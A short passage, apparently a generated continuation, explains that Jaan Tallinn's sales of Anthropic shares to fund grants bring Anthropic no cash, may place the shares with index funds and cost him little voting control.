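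Anthropic receives no cash when Tallinn sells his shares on the stock market. He originally invested to keep the shares away from people who didn't care about safety, but to pay for his grants he will have to sell to whoever offers the best price, quite possibly an index fund. He would lose almost no control, since even $10 billion of stock carried only about 0.6% of the general vote.
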